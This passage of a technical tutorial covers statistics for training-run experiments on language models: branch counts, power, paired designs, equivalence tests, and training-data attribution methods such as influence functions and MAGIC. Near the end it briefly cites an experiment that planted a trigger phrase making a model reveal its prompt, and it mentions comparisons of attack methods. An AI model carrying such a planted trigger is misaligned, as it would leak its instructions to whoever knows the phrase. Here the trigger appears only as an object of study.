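A network can sometimes bypass the block. The penalty applies only to direct attention between linked words, so information could still pass between them through a third word. Similarly, ablating a direction may leave a copy of the feature elsewhere in the activations. Researchers can check for this with new probes at several layers, as they can after an ordinary ablation.

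Substitutes make results from the two-by-two design harder to interpret, because the effect that remains under the block may depend on something that would never have formed in a normal run. Comparing the block with an ablation after training can show whether this is likely. In the earlier bracket example, the difference between training with and without code was 4 points when the feature was removed from finished branches and 8 points when it was blocked during training. The extra 4 points could come from a substitute that the model learned from code once the feature was unavailable.

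Neither figure is definitive, because each method has a drawback. Ablation gives the network no time to adapt, but it can break other parts that had come to rely on the feature. Blocking the feature during training avoids that damage but allows a substitute to form. Blocking the feature briefly, starting just before it normally appears, is a useful compromise, and measuring at several points along each branch can show when a substitute begins to replace the feature.

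## How many branches does a causal claim need?

Several of the invented examples so far rely on having enough branches to make noise negligible. The number needed depends on how much branches vary by chance, the smallest effect that matters, and whether the claim is about one checkpoint or a training method in general.

### One branch is one observation

A thousand prompts put to one branch measure that branch precisely, but it remains one training run. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the variation between runs from the noise of the test items. For the average accuracy of $n$ branches, each tested on its own sample of $m$ questions, their result takes the form

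$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{v}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between branches and $v$ is the variance of a single answer. More questions shrink only the second term.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 4 points, like the spread of the three control branches in the bracket example, and accuracy is about 80%. With 1,000 questions, one branch's score has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Using 10,000 questions reduces it only to 4.0. The average score of ten branches, each tested on 1,000 questions, has a standard deviation of 1.3.

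Treating answers rather than branches as independent samples can make random variation between branches look like an effect of the change. Suppose one treated branch scores 85% and one control branch scores 80%. A test that treats all 2,000 answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.003, which would mean that a difference at least this large had about a 0.3% chance of occurring if the change had no effect. But two control branches would differ by 5 points or more about 40% of the time.

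Usually all branches answer the same questions, so some of the noise from the choice of questions cancels when they are compared. Knopov and Shvai point out that the conclusion then applies to that test set, and that training more branches can't show whether another test would give a different answer.

Measurements along one run are not independent observations either. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained one model per condition and acknowledges that this rules out formal inference, because neighbouring training steps have correlated losses. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts all the runs restarted from one parent's checkpoints as repeated measurements of that parent. The parent run is the right unit to count for a claim about a training recipe, but for a claim about one checkpoint the unit is the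 branch, or the pair of branches if they share noise.

### A formula for two groups

To compare $n$ control branches with $n$ treated branches that don't share noise, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{d^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between branches given the same treatment and $d$ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the rate of false positives at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$, which statisticians call 80% power. With $s = 4$ points and $d = 5$ points,

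$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 16}{25} \approx 10$$

The formula assumes $s$ is known, but the experimenter has to estimate it from the same few branches and so needs slightly more of them, 11 or 12 per group.

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many branches. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same formula to a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per group, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99.

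In reverse, the calculation shows what a given number of branches can detect with 80% power, including the small-sample correction:

| Branches per group | Smallest detectable effect | In points, if $s = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 $s$ | 23 |
| 3 | 3.1 $s$ | 12 |
| 5 | 2.0 $s$ | 8 |
| 10 | 1.3 $s$ | 5 |
| 20 | 0.9 $s$ | 4 |

With three branches per group, an experiment has only about a 22% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. When it does detect the effect, it usually overestimates it, because with an estimated $s$ of 4 the difference has to exceed about 9 points to be significant. If researchers report only the significant effects from small experiments, the reported effects will therefore be too large.

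The $s$ in the formula is the standard deviation of single branches, which is easy to confuse with the smaller standard error of their average. Using the standard error from three branches would cut the calculated $n$ to a third of what it should be.

A statistically significant effect also may not appear in every run. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting the probability that a single run of one method beats a single run of the other. If the true effect is 5 points and $s$ is 4, a treated branch beats an unrelated control branch 81% of the time. Someone who compared one of each would get the direction wrong in almost one case in five, even if a larger experiment had firmly established the average effect.

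### Sharing noise within pairs

Pairing each treated branch with a control branch that has the same data order and seeds can reduce the number needed considerably. If both groups have standard deviation $s$ and the scores within a pair have correlation $\rho$, the difference has variance

$$s_d^2 = 2s^2(1-\rho)$$

and the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, s_d^2}{d^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.7$, the formula gives about 3 pairs for the same 5-point effect. After the small-sample correction, which matters more here, 5 pairs give 77% power and 6 give about 88%. Six pairs are 12 branches, about half as many as without pairing.

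As the two branches drift apart, they respond differently to the same batches and the correlation falls. Pairing therefore helps less when the branch point is early, the branch is long or the training is reinforcement learning. The next table keeps $s$ at 4 and $d$ at 5 points.

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs from the formula | Pairs for at least 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 6 |
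| 0.3 | 7 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 13 |

Pairing requires only about one extra branch per group even when the correlation has fallen to zero, so there is little reason to avoid it.

Even when scores within pairs are highly correlated, their differences can vary widely if the treatment makes the branches more variable. In the bracket example, the correlation is 0.97, but the treated branches vary almost four times as much as the controls, so the differences of −18, −1 and −23 points have a standard deviation of 11.5. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating $s_d$ directly from such differences, which is safer. With an effect of 14 points and an $s_d$ of 11.5, the researchers would need 8 pairs for 80% power. Their interval included zero because they had only 3.

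Runs in the same pair should share their noise, which should vary from pair to pair. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, using 200 seeds for each, in five image, language and biology tasks. Resampling the training data usually contributed the most variance, and initial weights and data order each generally contributed less than half as much. They advise randomising as many sources as possible. If all the pairs in a branching experiment used the same data order, any peculiarity of that order would affect every pair, and adding pairs would not average it out.

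### Features that are present or absent

If each branch either has the feature or lacks it, Fisher's exact test can compare the two groups without assuming a normal distribution. Suppose the feature forms in all three control branches and none of the three treated ones. If the treatment made no difference, any three of the six branches were equally likely to be the ones with the feature. There are 20 ways to choose three branches from six, and only one puts all three in the control group. A two-sided test also counts the opposite split, with all three in the treated group, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four branches in each group there are 70 ways, so a perfect split gives 2/70, or 0.029.

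| Branches per group | All controls, no treated | All controls, one treated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

With three branches per group, even a perfect split between control and treated branches cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. With four per group, a perfect split is significant, but a single exception makes the result non-significant. If the feature forms in 90% of control branches and 10% of treated ones, four per group will give a perfect split only 43% of the time. Even for an effect this large, 80% power requires seven branches per group.

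Paired branches need a different test, because a pair is only evidence for a direction if one branch has the feature and the other doesn't. If the treatment is as likely to create the feature as to remove it, each pair that differs has an even chance of going either way. When $k$ pairs differ, all in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is $2/2^k$. Five pairs give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so the experimenter needs at least six pairs that differ to get below 0.05. Where a continuous score exists, it usually makes better use of the pairing.

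Sometimes the feature never appears in a group, and the experimenter wants to know how common it could still be. If its true frequency is $p$, the probability of missing it in all $n$ branches is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After ten branches without the feature, its frequency could still be as high as 30% by this rule, or 26% by the exact calculation. The rule is too rough for very small $n$. After three branches without the feature, the exact limit is 63%. Showing that a harmful trait appears in fewer than 5% of runs takes about 60 branches without a single case.

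### Several parents

More branches from one checkpoint can't show how the effect varies between parents. Suppose the true effect has a standard deviation of $\tau$ between parents, and the experimenter trains $K$ pairs from each of $P$ parents. The standard error of the average effect is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{P} + \frac{s_d^2}{PK}}$$

The next table shows three ways to divide 12 pairs when $\tau$ is 3 points and $s_d$ is 3.1 points, as in the example with a correlation of 0.7. The last column comes from a standard test on the parents' average effects.

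| Parents | Pairs from each | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.1 | Can't be estimated |
| 4 | 3 | 1.7 | ±5.6 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.2 | ±2.7 |

With one parent, even an unlimited number of pairs would leave a standard error of 3 points for the effect across parents. The scatter among the 12 pairs gives a standard error of only 0.9, which is correct for the average effect on that checkpoint but much too small for a claim about the training recipe. To support a claim about the recipe, the experimenter should either average the pairs within each parent first or use a statistical model that groups them by parent, as *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* does.

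Training new parents is expensive, so the most efficient design depends on cost. If a parent costs $C$ and a pair of branches costs $c$, the best number of pairs per parent is about

$$K = \frac{s_d}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}}$$

Suppose a parent takes 100,000 steps and each branch takes 2,000, so a pair takes 4,000. With the values above, about five pairs per parent is best. If suitable parents already exist, using them takes almost no extra compute, so one pair from each is most efficient. However, separating the variation between parents from the noise within them requires at least two pairs per parent.

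Chang and colleagues show that results from a single parent model can be misleading. In their safety experiments, estimating the average failure rate for a pretraining data collection from one parent gave a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, about as large as the real differences between collections. Using three parents reduced it to 2.0 points. Comparing two collections with one parent each reversed the order given by the six-parent averages in 23% of cases.

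They also compared attack methods. When one method led another by 10 to 20 points on a model, the lead reversed in 2% of comparisons with a second branch of the same parent, but in 25% of comparisons with a model from another parent trained on the same data. A ranking that rarely changes between branches of one parent can therefore still depend on that parent.

Each design supports a different claim:

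| Design | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| One pair with shared noise | The effect of the change on one run |
| Many pairs from one checkpoint | The average effect on that checkpoint |
| Pairs from several parents trained the same way | The average effect under that training recipe |
| Pairs from parents with different recipes | The range of effects across the kinds of model tested |

None of these establishes an effect on models in general, because researchers can't draw a random sample from all possible architectures and datasets. The best available evidence is the same effect in many different recipes, with the number of recipes as the sample size. Schreiber and Goldstein's 48 branches, for example, give 12 observations about how models respond to insecure code. Averaging over those models would also hide that a few reacted strongly and many hardly at all.

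### Pilot branches

All these calculations need an estimate of $s$ or $s_d$, which usually comes from a pilot experiment. Control branches are a good start because they can run before the treatment is chosen, and most can be reused in the main experiment.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows why the pilot should come first. It reports fine-tuning a 35-billion-weight model with three seeds. Two runs scored about 76% and the third scored 68.7%. The standard deviation, about 4.4 points, was larger than the effect of any data or method change the project had tested. The paper concludes that single-run differences at this scale are noise and advises running this check before the experiments it is meant to support.

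The paper also reports that a drop of about 8 points happens in roughly one run in three. With one failure in three runs, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 1% to 91%. If branches divide into normal and failed runs, the experimenter should estimate both how often they fail and how the successful ones score.

A small pilot can badly underestimate the spread. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, simulated this for reinforcement learning. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation was 6% too low on average, and an error of 40% was not unusual. In one of their examples, such an error would lead the experimenter to use 7 runs per group instead of the required 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a larger main experiment than the formula suggests.

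A team may be unable to run twenty full branches, but it can still calculate the uncertainty in a smaller pilot. For an estimate of $s = 4$, the formula gives 10 branches per group. The next table shows the range that this estimate allows.

| Pilot branches | 95% interval for $s$ | Branches the formula could require |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1–25 | 3–396 |
| 6 | 2.5–9.8 | 4–60 |
| 20 | 3.0–5.8 | 6–21 |

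*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) fine-tuned speech models with six seeds and calculated that detecting a difference would take between 1 and 94 seeds, depending on the fairness measure and the size of the difference. The paper describes these numbers as accurate only to an order of magnitude. They also changed by more than a factor of two with the amount of training data, so we can't assume that a spread measured in one experiment applies to another.

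Knopov and Shvai suggest using an upper confidence limit for the variance in the formula instead of the pilot's estimate. In their simulations, this made undersized experiments much less common. For six pilot branches with $s = 4$, the 80% upper limit on the standard deviation is 5.8 points, which raises the requirement from 10 to 21 branches per group. This takes much more compute, but a main experiment of half the necessary size may fail to answer the question, which would waste all of its branches.

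### Deciding when to stop

Adding branches until the result becomes significant produces too many false positives. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and the experimenter tests for an effect after every few branches. With one test the false-positive rate is 5%, but with five equally spaced tests it is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of branches before looking at any treated result. If stopping early would save a lot of compute, the experimenter can plan several tests and require stronger evidence at each one. For five equally spaced tests, a p-value threshold of 0.016 at each test keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. This calculation assumes fairly large groups, so with only a handful of branches it is better to simulate the exact stopping rule first.

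Checking the spread partway through is much less risky than checking the effect. An experimenter can look at the controls halfway, find that $s$ is 6 instead of 4, and add branches to both groups. Adding branches only to the condition that looks promising is riskier, because the decision depends on the result.

Choosing which branches to report causes the same kind of error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) criticised papers that reported only the best of several runs. If ten branches have no true effect and $s = 4$, the best three will average about 4.3 points above the true mean. The same paper also describes training one algorithm ten times and splitting the runs into two groups of five. A statistical test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Colas and colleagues got a similar false positive (p = 0.031) with two groups of five runs.

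Some tests are also unreliable with small groups of runs. Colas and colleagues compared random splits of 42 runs of one algorithm. With small groups, the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs, gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, came closer to 5%. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Resampling a thousand prompts doesn't avoid this problem, because the number of runs stays the same.

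### Testing many features or many causes

If an experimenter runs independent tests on 20 features at the 5% level and the treatment affects none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature would be tested at the 0.25% level.

When there are enough branches, the number required under this correction grows slowly with the number of features tested. In the example with $s = 4$ and $d = 5$, testing 20 features raises the formula's requirement from 10 to 19 branches per group. Testing the 16,384 features of a large crosscoder raises it to about 39. The small-sample correction increases these numbers further.

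Very small experiments can't reach significance after correction for multiple comparisons. With four branches per group and a present-or-absent outcome, the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. Correcting for just two features lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, so a result would not be significant even if the feature appeared in every branch of one group and none of the other.

Two alternatives work well for a large dictionary of features. One is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among the features reported as changed. This suits a search that will be followed by closer tests. The other is to divide the branches, using the first few pairs to choose the five most promising features. The experimenter could then train new pairs and test only those five, each at the 0.01 significance level. The first pairs cannot count in the second test because the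 features were chosen for looking different in them.

One set of branches can test several suspected causes at once. If the experimenter trains one branch for each of the 32 combinations of five data sources, each source is present in 16 branches and absent from the other 16. Five separate experiments of that size would need 160 branches, or 96 if they shared one control group.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used a design of this kind to compare 16 combinations of features of small language models. One seed per combination gave no direct measure of noise. A standard method that estimates noise from the spread of the effects themselves gave 0.0102 units of loss. Five runs of one combination and two of each of the others gave 0.0036, so relying on the first estimate could have hidden real effects. According to the paper, runs with the same data order may also have correlated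 errors, and two seeds are too few to measure this.

In a combined design, the average effect of a source depends on how often the other sources are present. When sources can replace each other, as the encyclopedias and textbooks can, the experimenter should also report their interaction and plan for enough branches to estimate it.

### Showing that a change has no effect

A nonsignificant difference may only mean that there were too few branches. This matters for placebo branches, because the claim that random deletions have no effect needs evidence as much as the claim that selected deletions have one.

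Equivalence testing addresses this by first setting a margin $\delta$ below which a difference is too small to matter. The experimenter then calculates a 90% interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. If the true difference is zero, the number of branches per group for 80% power is about

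$$n = \frac{2\,(1.64 + 1.28)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $s = 4$ and before the small-sample correction, a margin of 5 points needs about 11 branches per group, and a margin of 3 points needs about 30. If the branches were paired with a correlation of 0.7, roughly 3 and 9 pairs would be enough, also before the correction.

Knopov and Shvai applied this to an earlier experiment that compared two training methods with two runs each. The methods' scores on an image-recognition measure differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with a margin of 0.01, two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. The experiment would have needed about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

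### How many branches do researchers use?

Most published experiments use far fewer branches than these calculations suggest are needed. The table lists the number of branches for each condition. A separately trained model counts as a parent.

| Experiment | Parents | Branches per parent and condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nadkarni and colleagues, facts | 1 per model size | 5 |
| Nadkarni and colleagues, multiple-choice questions | 1 per model size | 3 |
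| Chen and colleagues, amount and timing of added texts | 1 | 1 |
| Ma, new or repeated strings | 25 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, bad advice | 1 | 3 |
| Dubiński and colleagues, educational code | 1 | 7 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, insecure code | 12 | 2 |
| Xiao and Aranguri, removed preference pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Chang and colleagues, order of safety training | 75 | 2 |

A few runs can be enough when the effect is much larger than the variation between runs. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents related to SciQ questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 41.5 points, while repeated runs had standard deviations of only 1.4 and 2.3 points. Three runs per condition are plenty for an effect of that size. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a similarly clear difference between two versions of a half-billion-weight model, each trained with three seeds. Their success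 rates differed by at least 0.042, while the original seed differed from the average of the two new ones by at most 0.0015.

However, three runs were too few to tell whether the DPR replacement caused the 3.8-point drop on MMLU in Nadkarni and colleagues' smaller model. The standard deviations were 0.8 and 2.8 points. If these are accurate, six runs per condition would have given about 80% power to detect a drop of that size. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviations, so six may not be the right number, but the calculation suggests that a few more runs could have settled the question.

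Ma's design is the strongest in the table for a claim about one training recipe. Each of the 25 parents had a branch for every condition, and with the largest additions all 25 differences went the same way. If each direction were equally likely, the chance of all 25 agreeing would be about 1 in 17 million. But the models were tiny, so training many parents took little compute.

Researchers often train fewer parent runs when the models are larger. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* trained three to five seeds per size for its controlled experiments with models of up to 64 million weights, but only one to three for models with 163 million and 431 million. Some of its comparisons on web text, including one with 7 billion weights, rest on single runs. The paper counts these as single runs, however many checkpoints they supplied.

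A few repeats could greatly strengthen Chen and colleagues' induction-head experiments. To compare ways of adding texts, they trained 25 models, one for each combination of text type, amount and timing, plus a baseline. This design can reveal broad patterns but doesn't directly measure the noise in any one setting. To test their main claim, someone could retrain the 14-million-weight model with eight new seeds, masking the selected texts in four runs and random texts in the other four. If the induction head reached a preset score by step 2,000 in all four random-text runs and in none of the selected-text runs, the p-value would be 0.029.

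## Can cheaper estimates replace branches?

Retraining the smallest Pythia model with eight new seeds is cheap, but for larger models the amount of compute limits how many suspected causes an experimenter can test. If each branch lasts $S$ steps, each condition has $B$ branches and there are $K$ conditions, the cost as a fraction of a parent run of $T$ steps is

$$\frac{S \times B \times K}{T}$$

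If the branches use a different batch size from the parent, the experimenter should count tokens instead of steps.

In the bracket example, each branch lasts 10,000 steps, and the researchers need about eight pairs for 80% power. If the parent lasts 100,000 steps, control, treated and placebo groups of eight branches each take 240,000 steps in total, or 2.4 parent runs. If the researchers didn't know which source of text to test and wanted to try 50, they would need 52 conditions, including control and placebo, which would take about 42 parent runs. Testing millions of documents one at a time is infeasible.

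Training data attribution is the field that tries to estimate the effect of removing a text without retraining the model.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly less. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, set out the standard derivation. If training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples, removing example $i$ changes a measurement $F$ by about

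$$F(W_{-i}) - F(W) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla F(W)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(W)$$

The last term, $\nabla \ell_i$, is the gradient of the example's loss. Without the example, the weights move in the direction that raises this loss. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse makes the movement small in sharply curved directions, where moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and large in flat ones. $\nabla F$ converts the movement of the weights into a change in the measurement.

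A model with one weight shows how well this works. Suppose we fit $w$ to 100 numbers with mean 0 by minimising the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$, which makes $w$ their mean. If we remove a 5, the formula predicts that $w$ moves to −0.050, and it actually moves to −0.051. But if half the numbers are 5 and half are −5, and we remove all the fives, the 50 estimates add up to −2.5, while $w$ actually moves to −5. The sum is too small because the formula ignores that removing the fives also gives each remaining number more influence on $w$.

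The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that a small reweighting moves the model smoothly to a new minimum nearby. Language models don't meet these assumptions, because their loss has many minima and developers usually stop training while it is still falling. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that influence functions may struggle with models that have not converged, which includes nearly every checkpoint an experimenter would branch from. There may also be no nearby minimum, since Kwok and colleagues found that a tiny disturbance early in training can send a network to a different basin.

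The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues used the score of one attention head as $F$ and restricted the calculation to that head's weights. This let them rank texts for OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Retraining those models without the top-ranked texts would have taken too much compute, so at that scale they only inspected the texts.

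### Differentiating through the training run

Another approach estimates how sensitive the final weights are to a training example by following the steps that training took. The weights don't need to be at a minimum of the loss. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), following these steps lets the estimate account for the learning-rate schedule and for when in the run the example appeared.

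Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute this sensitivity exactly. They give each example a multiplier $c_i$, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is removed. The initial weights, data order and other noise stay fixed, so the measurement is a function $f(c)$ of the multipliers alone. The prediction is a straight line:

$$\hat f(c) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial c_i}\,(c_i - 1)$$

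To get the derivatives, the program works backwards through the run:

1. It computes how the measurement depends on the final weights.
2. It restores the state and batch of the last step, and calculates how much each example in the batch affected the measurement through that step.
3. It carries the gradient back to the state before the step.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the start, adding up each example's contributions.

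This requires the deterministic replay described earlier. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single backward pass gives predictions for every possible subset of the data, because it covers every training example. But each measurement needs its own pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by removing random sets of examples, retraining with the same noise, and correlating the predicted losses with the actual ones. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for fine-tuning an adapter on Gemma 2B. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on the image network and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's predictions were less accurate with 20% of the data removed, because a linear approximation is less accurate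 further from the original dataset.

Removing random examples is a fairly easy test of an estimate because their effects mostly cancel. An experimenter usually wants to remove the top-ranked examples, whose effects all point the same way. If the scores of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images follow a normal distribution around zero, removing the top 1% has a predicted effect about 60 times as large as removing a typical random 1%. High accuracy on small changes doesn't guarantee that a linear estimate stays accurate for changes this large.

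The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the multipliers changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix this by starting the analysis after a few hundred steps of ordinary training, but the analysis then leaves out the texts used in those steps.

### From full runs to short windows

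*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on small language models pretrained from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", verbal procedures and code. The test set was 200 problems that require adding first and then multiplying, a type that never appeared in the training data.

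MAGIC failed when applied to a full run. In the model with 86 million weights, the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% with every step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies it by more than $10^{52}$. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about $10^{38}$, so 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient made the scores finite, but their correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. Each figure comes from just 12 retrained models, so the true correlation could be moderate, but not near 0.9.

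A formula that Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive for plain gradient descent helps to explain the growth. If $r_t$ is the effect of downweighting an example on the weights at step $t$, then

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta}{B_t} \nabla \ell_i(W_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian for the batch, $B_t$ is the number of examples in it, and the last term applies only when the batch contains the example. In a direction where the loss curves upwards, the first term normally shrinks the effect at each step. Where the loss curves downwards, the effect grows at each step, like the tiny disturbances that separate two copies of a network. The models in *MathaMAGICal* trained with AdamW, which has a more complicated formula, but repeated multiplication causes the same problem there.

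MAGIC predicted much better over short windows. Lee and colleagues continued a model with 152 million weights for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints and applied MAGIC only to those steps. The median correlation between its predictions and the retraining results was about 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the fourth, which started when the model could solve 17 of the 200 test problems. The predictions were least accurate as the skill was appearing, which is often when an experimenter most wants to know what causes it.

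In the smaller model, extending the window to 400 steps lowered the correlation to −0.08. The longer windows also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only reason. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found that length and learning rate control the error of simpler methods that follow the training run, but it did not analyze MAGIC. Lee and colleagues also tried a method that needs even less compute, comparing gradients at a single checkpoint. In the windows they tested, its estimates had almost no correlation with the retraining results.

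The scores for individual blocks of text applied only to one run. When the researchers scored the same blocks with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the correlations between the rankings were between −0.01 and 0.09. MAGIC estimates the single-draw effect $\delta(u)$, which for a single block apparently depends almost entirely on the draw. Patterns across whole formats did repeat, with worked examples and single facts always over-represented among the blocks with the most extreme scores.

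Lee and colleagues tested whole formats directly by training branches from the checkpoint where the skill was appearing, with three seeds per condition. For each branch, they left out an eighth of the text and trained on the rest eight times.

| Text removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
| Code | 139 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

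The estimates picked out the two formats that mattered most, but they did not predict the direction of the effect. Worked examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was close to zero. Only the branches showed that the model couldn't learn the skill without worked examples. Even this result is ambiguous, because the test problems use the same layout as the worked examples. The model may have needed the examples to learn the layout as well as the arithmetic.

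These 18 branches trained on about 55% as much text as the parent run, counting repeats. Checking the estimates took more training. Each window needed 48 retrained branches, which together trained on about 42% as much text as the parent, so the four windows took about as much training as 1.7 parent runs. Each window gave scores for 25,600 blocks. Removing each of one window's blocks in its own branch would take about as much training as 220 parent runs.

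### When noise is larger than the effect

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) argue in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that the effect of a single example is often too small to distinguish from training noise. They trained small image networks with and without each example and measured the change in loss on every test image. For each version of the dataset, they trained ten networks and used the last five checkpoints of each.

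On 150 images of handwritten digits, the average p-value for an example's effect was 0.33 when the initial weights varied, but 0.025 when only the batches did. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the averages were 0.69 and 0.49. Larger networks also tended to have higher p-values. If removing an example had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so the 0.69 suggests that this test is not well calibrated. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than the exact numbers.

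Nguyen and colleagues also compared the average estimates from influence functions and simpler gradient methods with the average effects of retraining, and found no useful correlation. They recommend relying on attribution only when an example's effect is consistent across runs. Such cases were rare but appeared in most of the experiments.

The objection is weaker for groups of similar texts, because their effects can add up while the noise between branches stays about the same. Suppose one text changes a score by 0.01 points and branches have a standard deviation of 4 points. Detecting that effect would take about 2.5 million branches per condition. If a thousand such texts together change the score by 10 points, four branches per condition are enough.

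Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by fixing the noise and predicting the effect on one particular run. Averaging accurate single-run predictions over many seeds would also give the average effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that even the average is too narrow a target. Because training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible models, they think attribution should predict how the whole distribution changes when an example is removed.

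They propose measuring the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to move to become the other. To estimate these without retraining, they train several models with different noise and differentiate through each run, which gives a predicted set of retrained models to compare with the originals. In a small regression problem, removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs, so a ranking based on averages would have missed that data point.

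This better describes what an experimenter wants to know, but it still requires several runs. Testing for a change in spread also takes many branches. If scores are normally distributed, detecting a doubling of the standard deviation with 80% power takes about 18 branches per group.

### Branching from the finished model

Often only the final weights are public, so nobody outside the company can retrain the model or replay its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose further training as the standard for judging estimates in this case. Starting from the final model, the experimenter trains one copy on all the data and another without example $i$. The score is

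$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_u\big[F(W'_{-i}(u)) - F(W'(u))\big]$$

where $W'$ and $W'_{-i}$ are the weights after further training with and without the example, and $u$ is the training noise. This is a branching experiment with its branch point at the end of training and the copy trained on all the data as its control.

Wei and colleagues compared this standard with eight gradient-based methods, using 50 or 100 training examples per dataset and 100 seeds for each example. Testing 50 examples required 5,000 runs, though averaging over 10 or 20 seeds gave most of the benefit. Simple comparisons of gradients matched the standard well after a little further training, then less well as training continued. Influence functions matched it more steadily, but never as closely as the simple comparisons did at their best. All the methods matched the standard much less closely on CIFAR-10 and a text classification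 task than on small tabular datasets.

Further training measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, which can differ from how much the example contributed. Like any very late branch, it can miss data that the model learned from earlier and no longer needs.

### Ten experiments in one run

Testing several causes in one run can also save compute. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained a 1.5-billion-weight OLMo 2 model for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments built in. Nine changed the training text and one added noise to its numerical representation. Together they affected 1.8% of the tokens. The control was the original OLMo 2 model, trained on the same data in the same order.

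One experiment added test questions with their answers to the training data. Questions repeated four times raised the model's score by about 1 point, and questions repeated 144 times raised it by 19. Another taught the model invented facts, tested how well it knew them every 1,000 steps, and adjusted how often they appeared. A third planted a trigger phrase that made the model reveal its prompt. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five gave broadly the same results.

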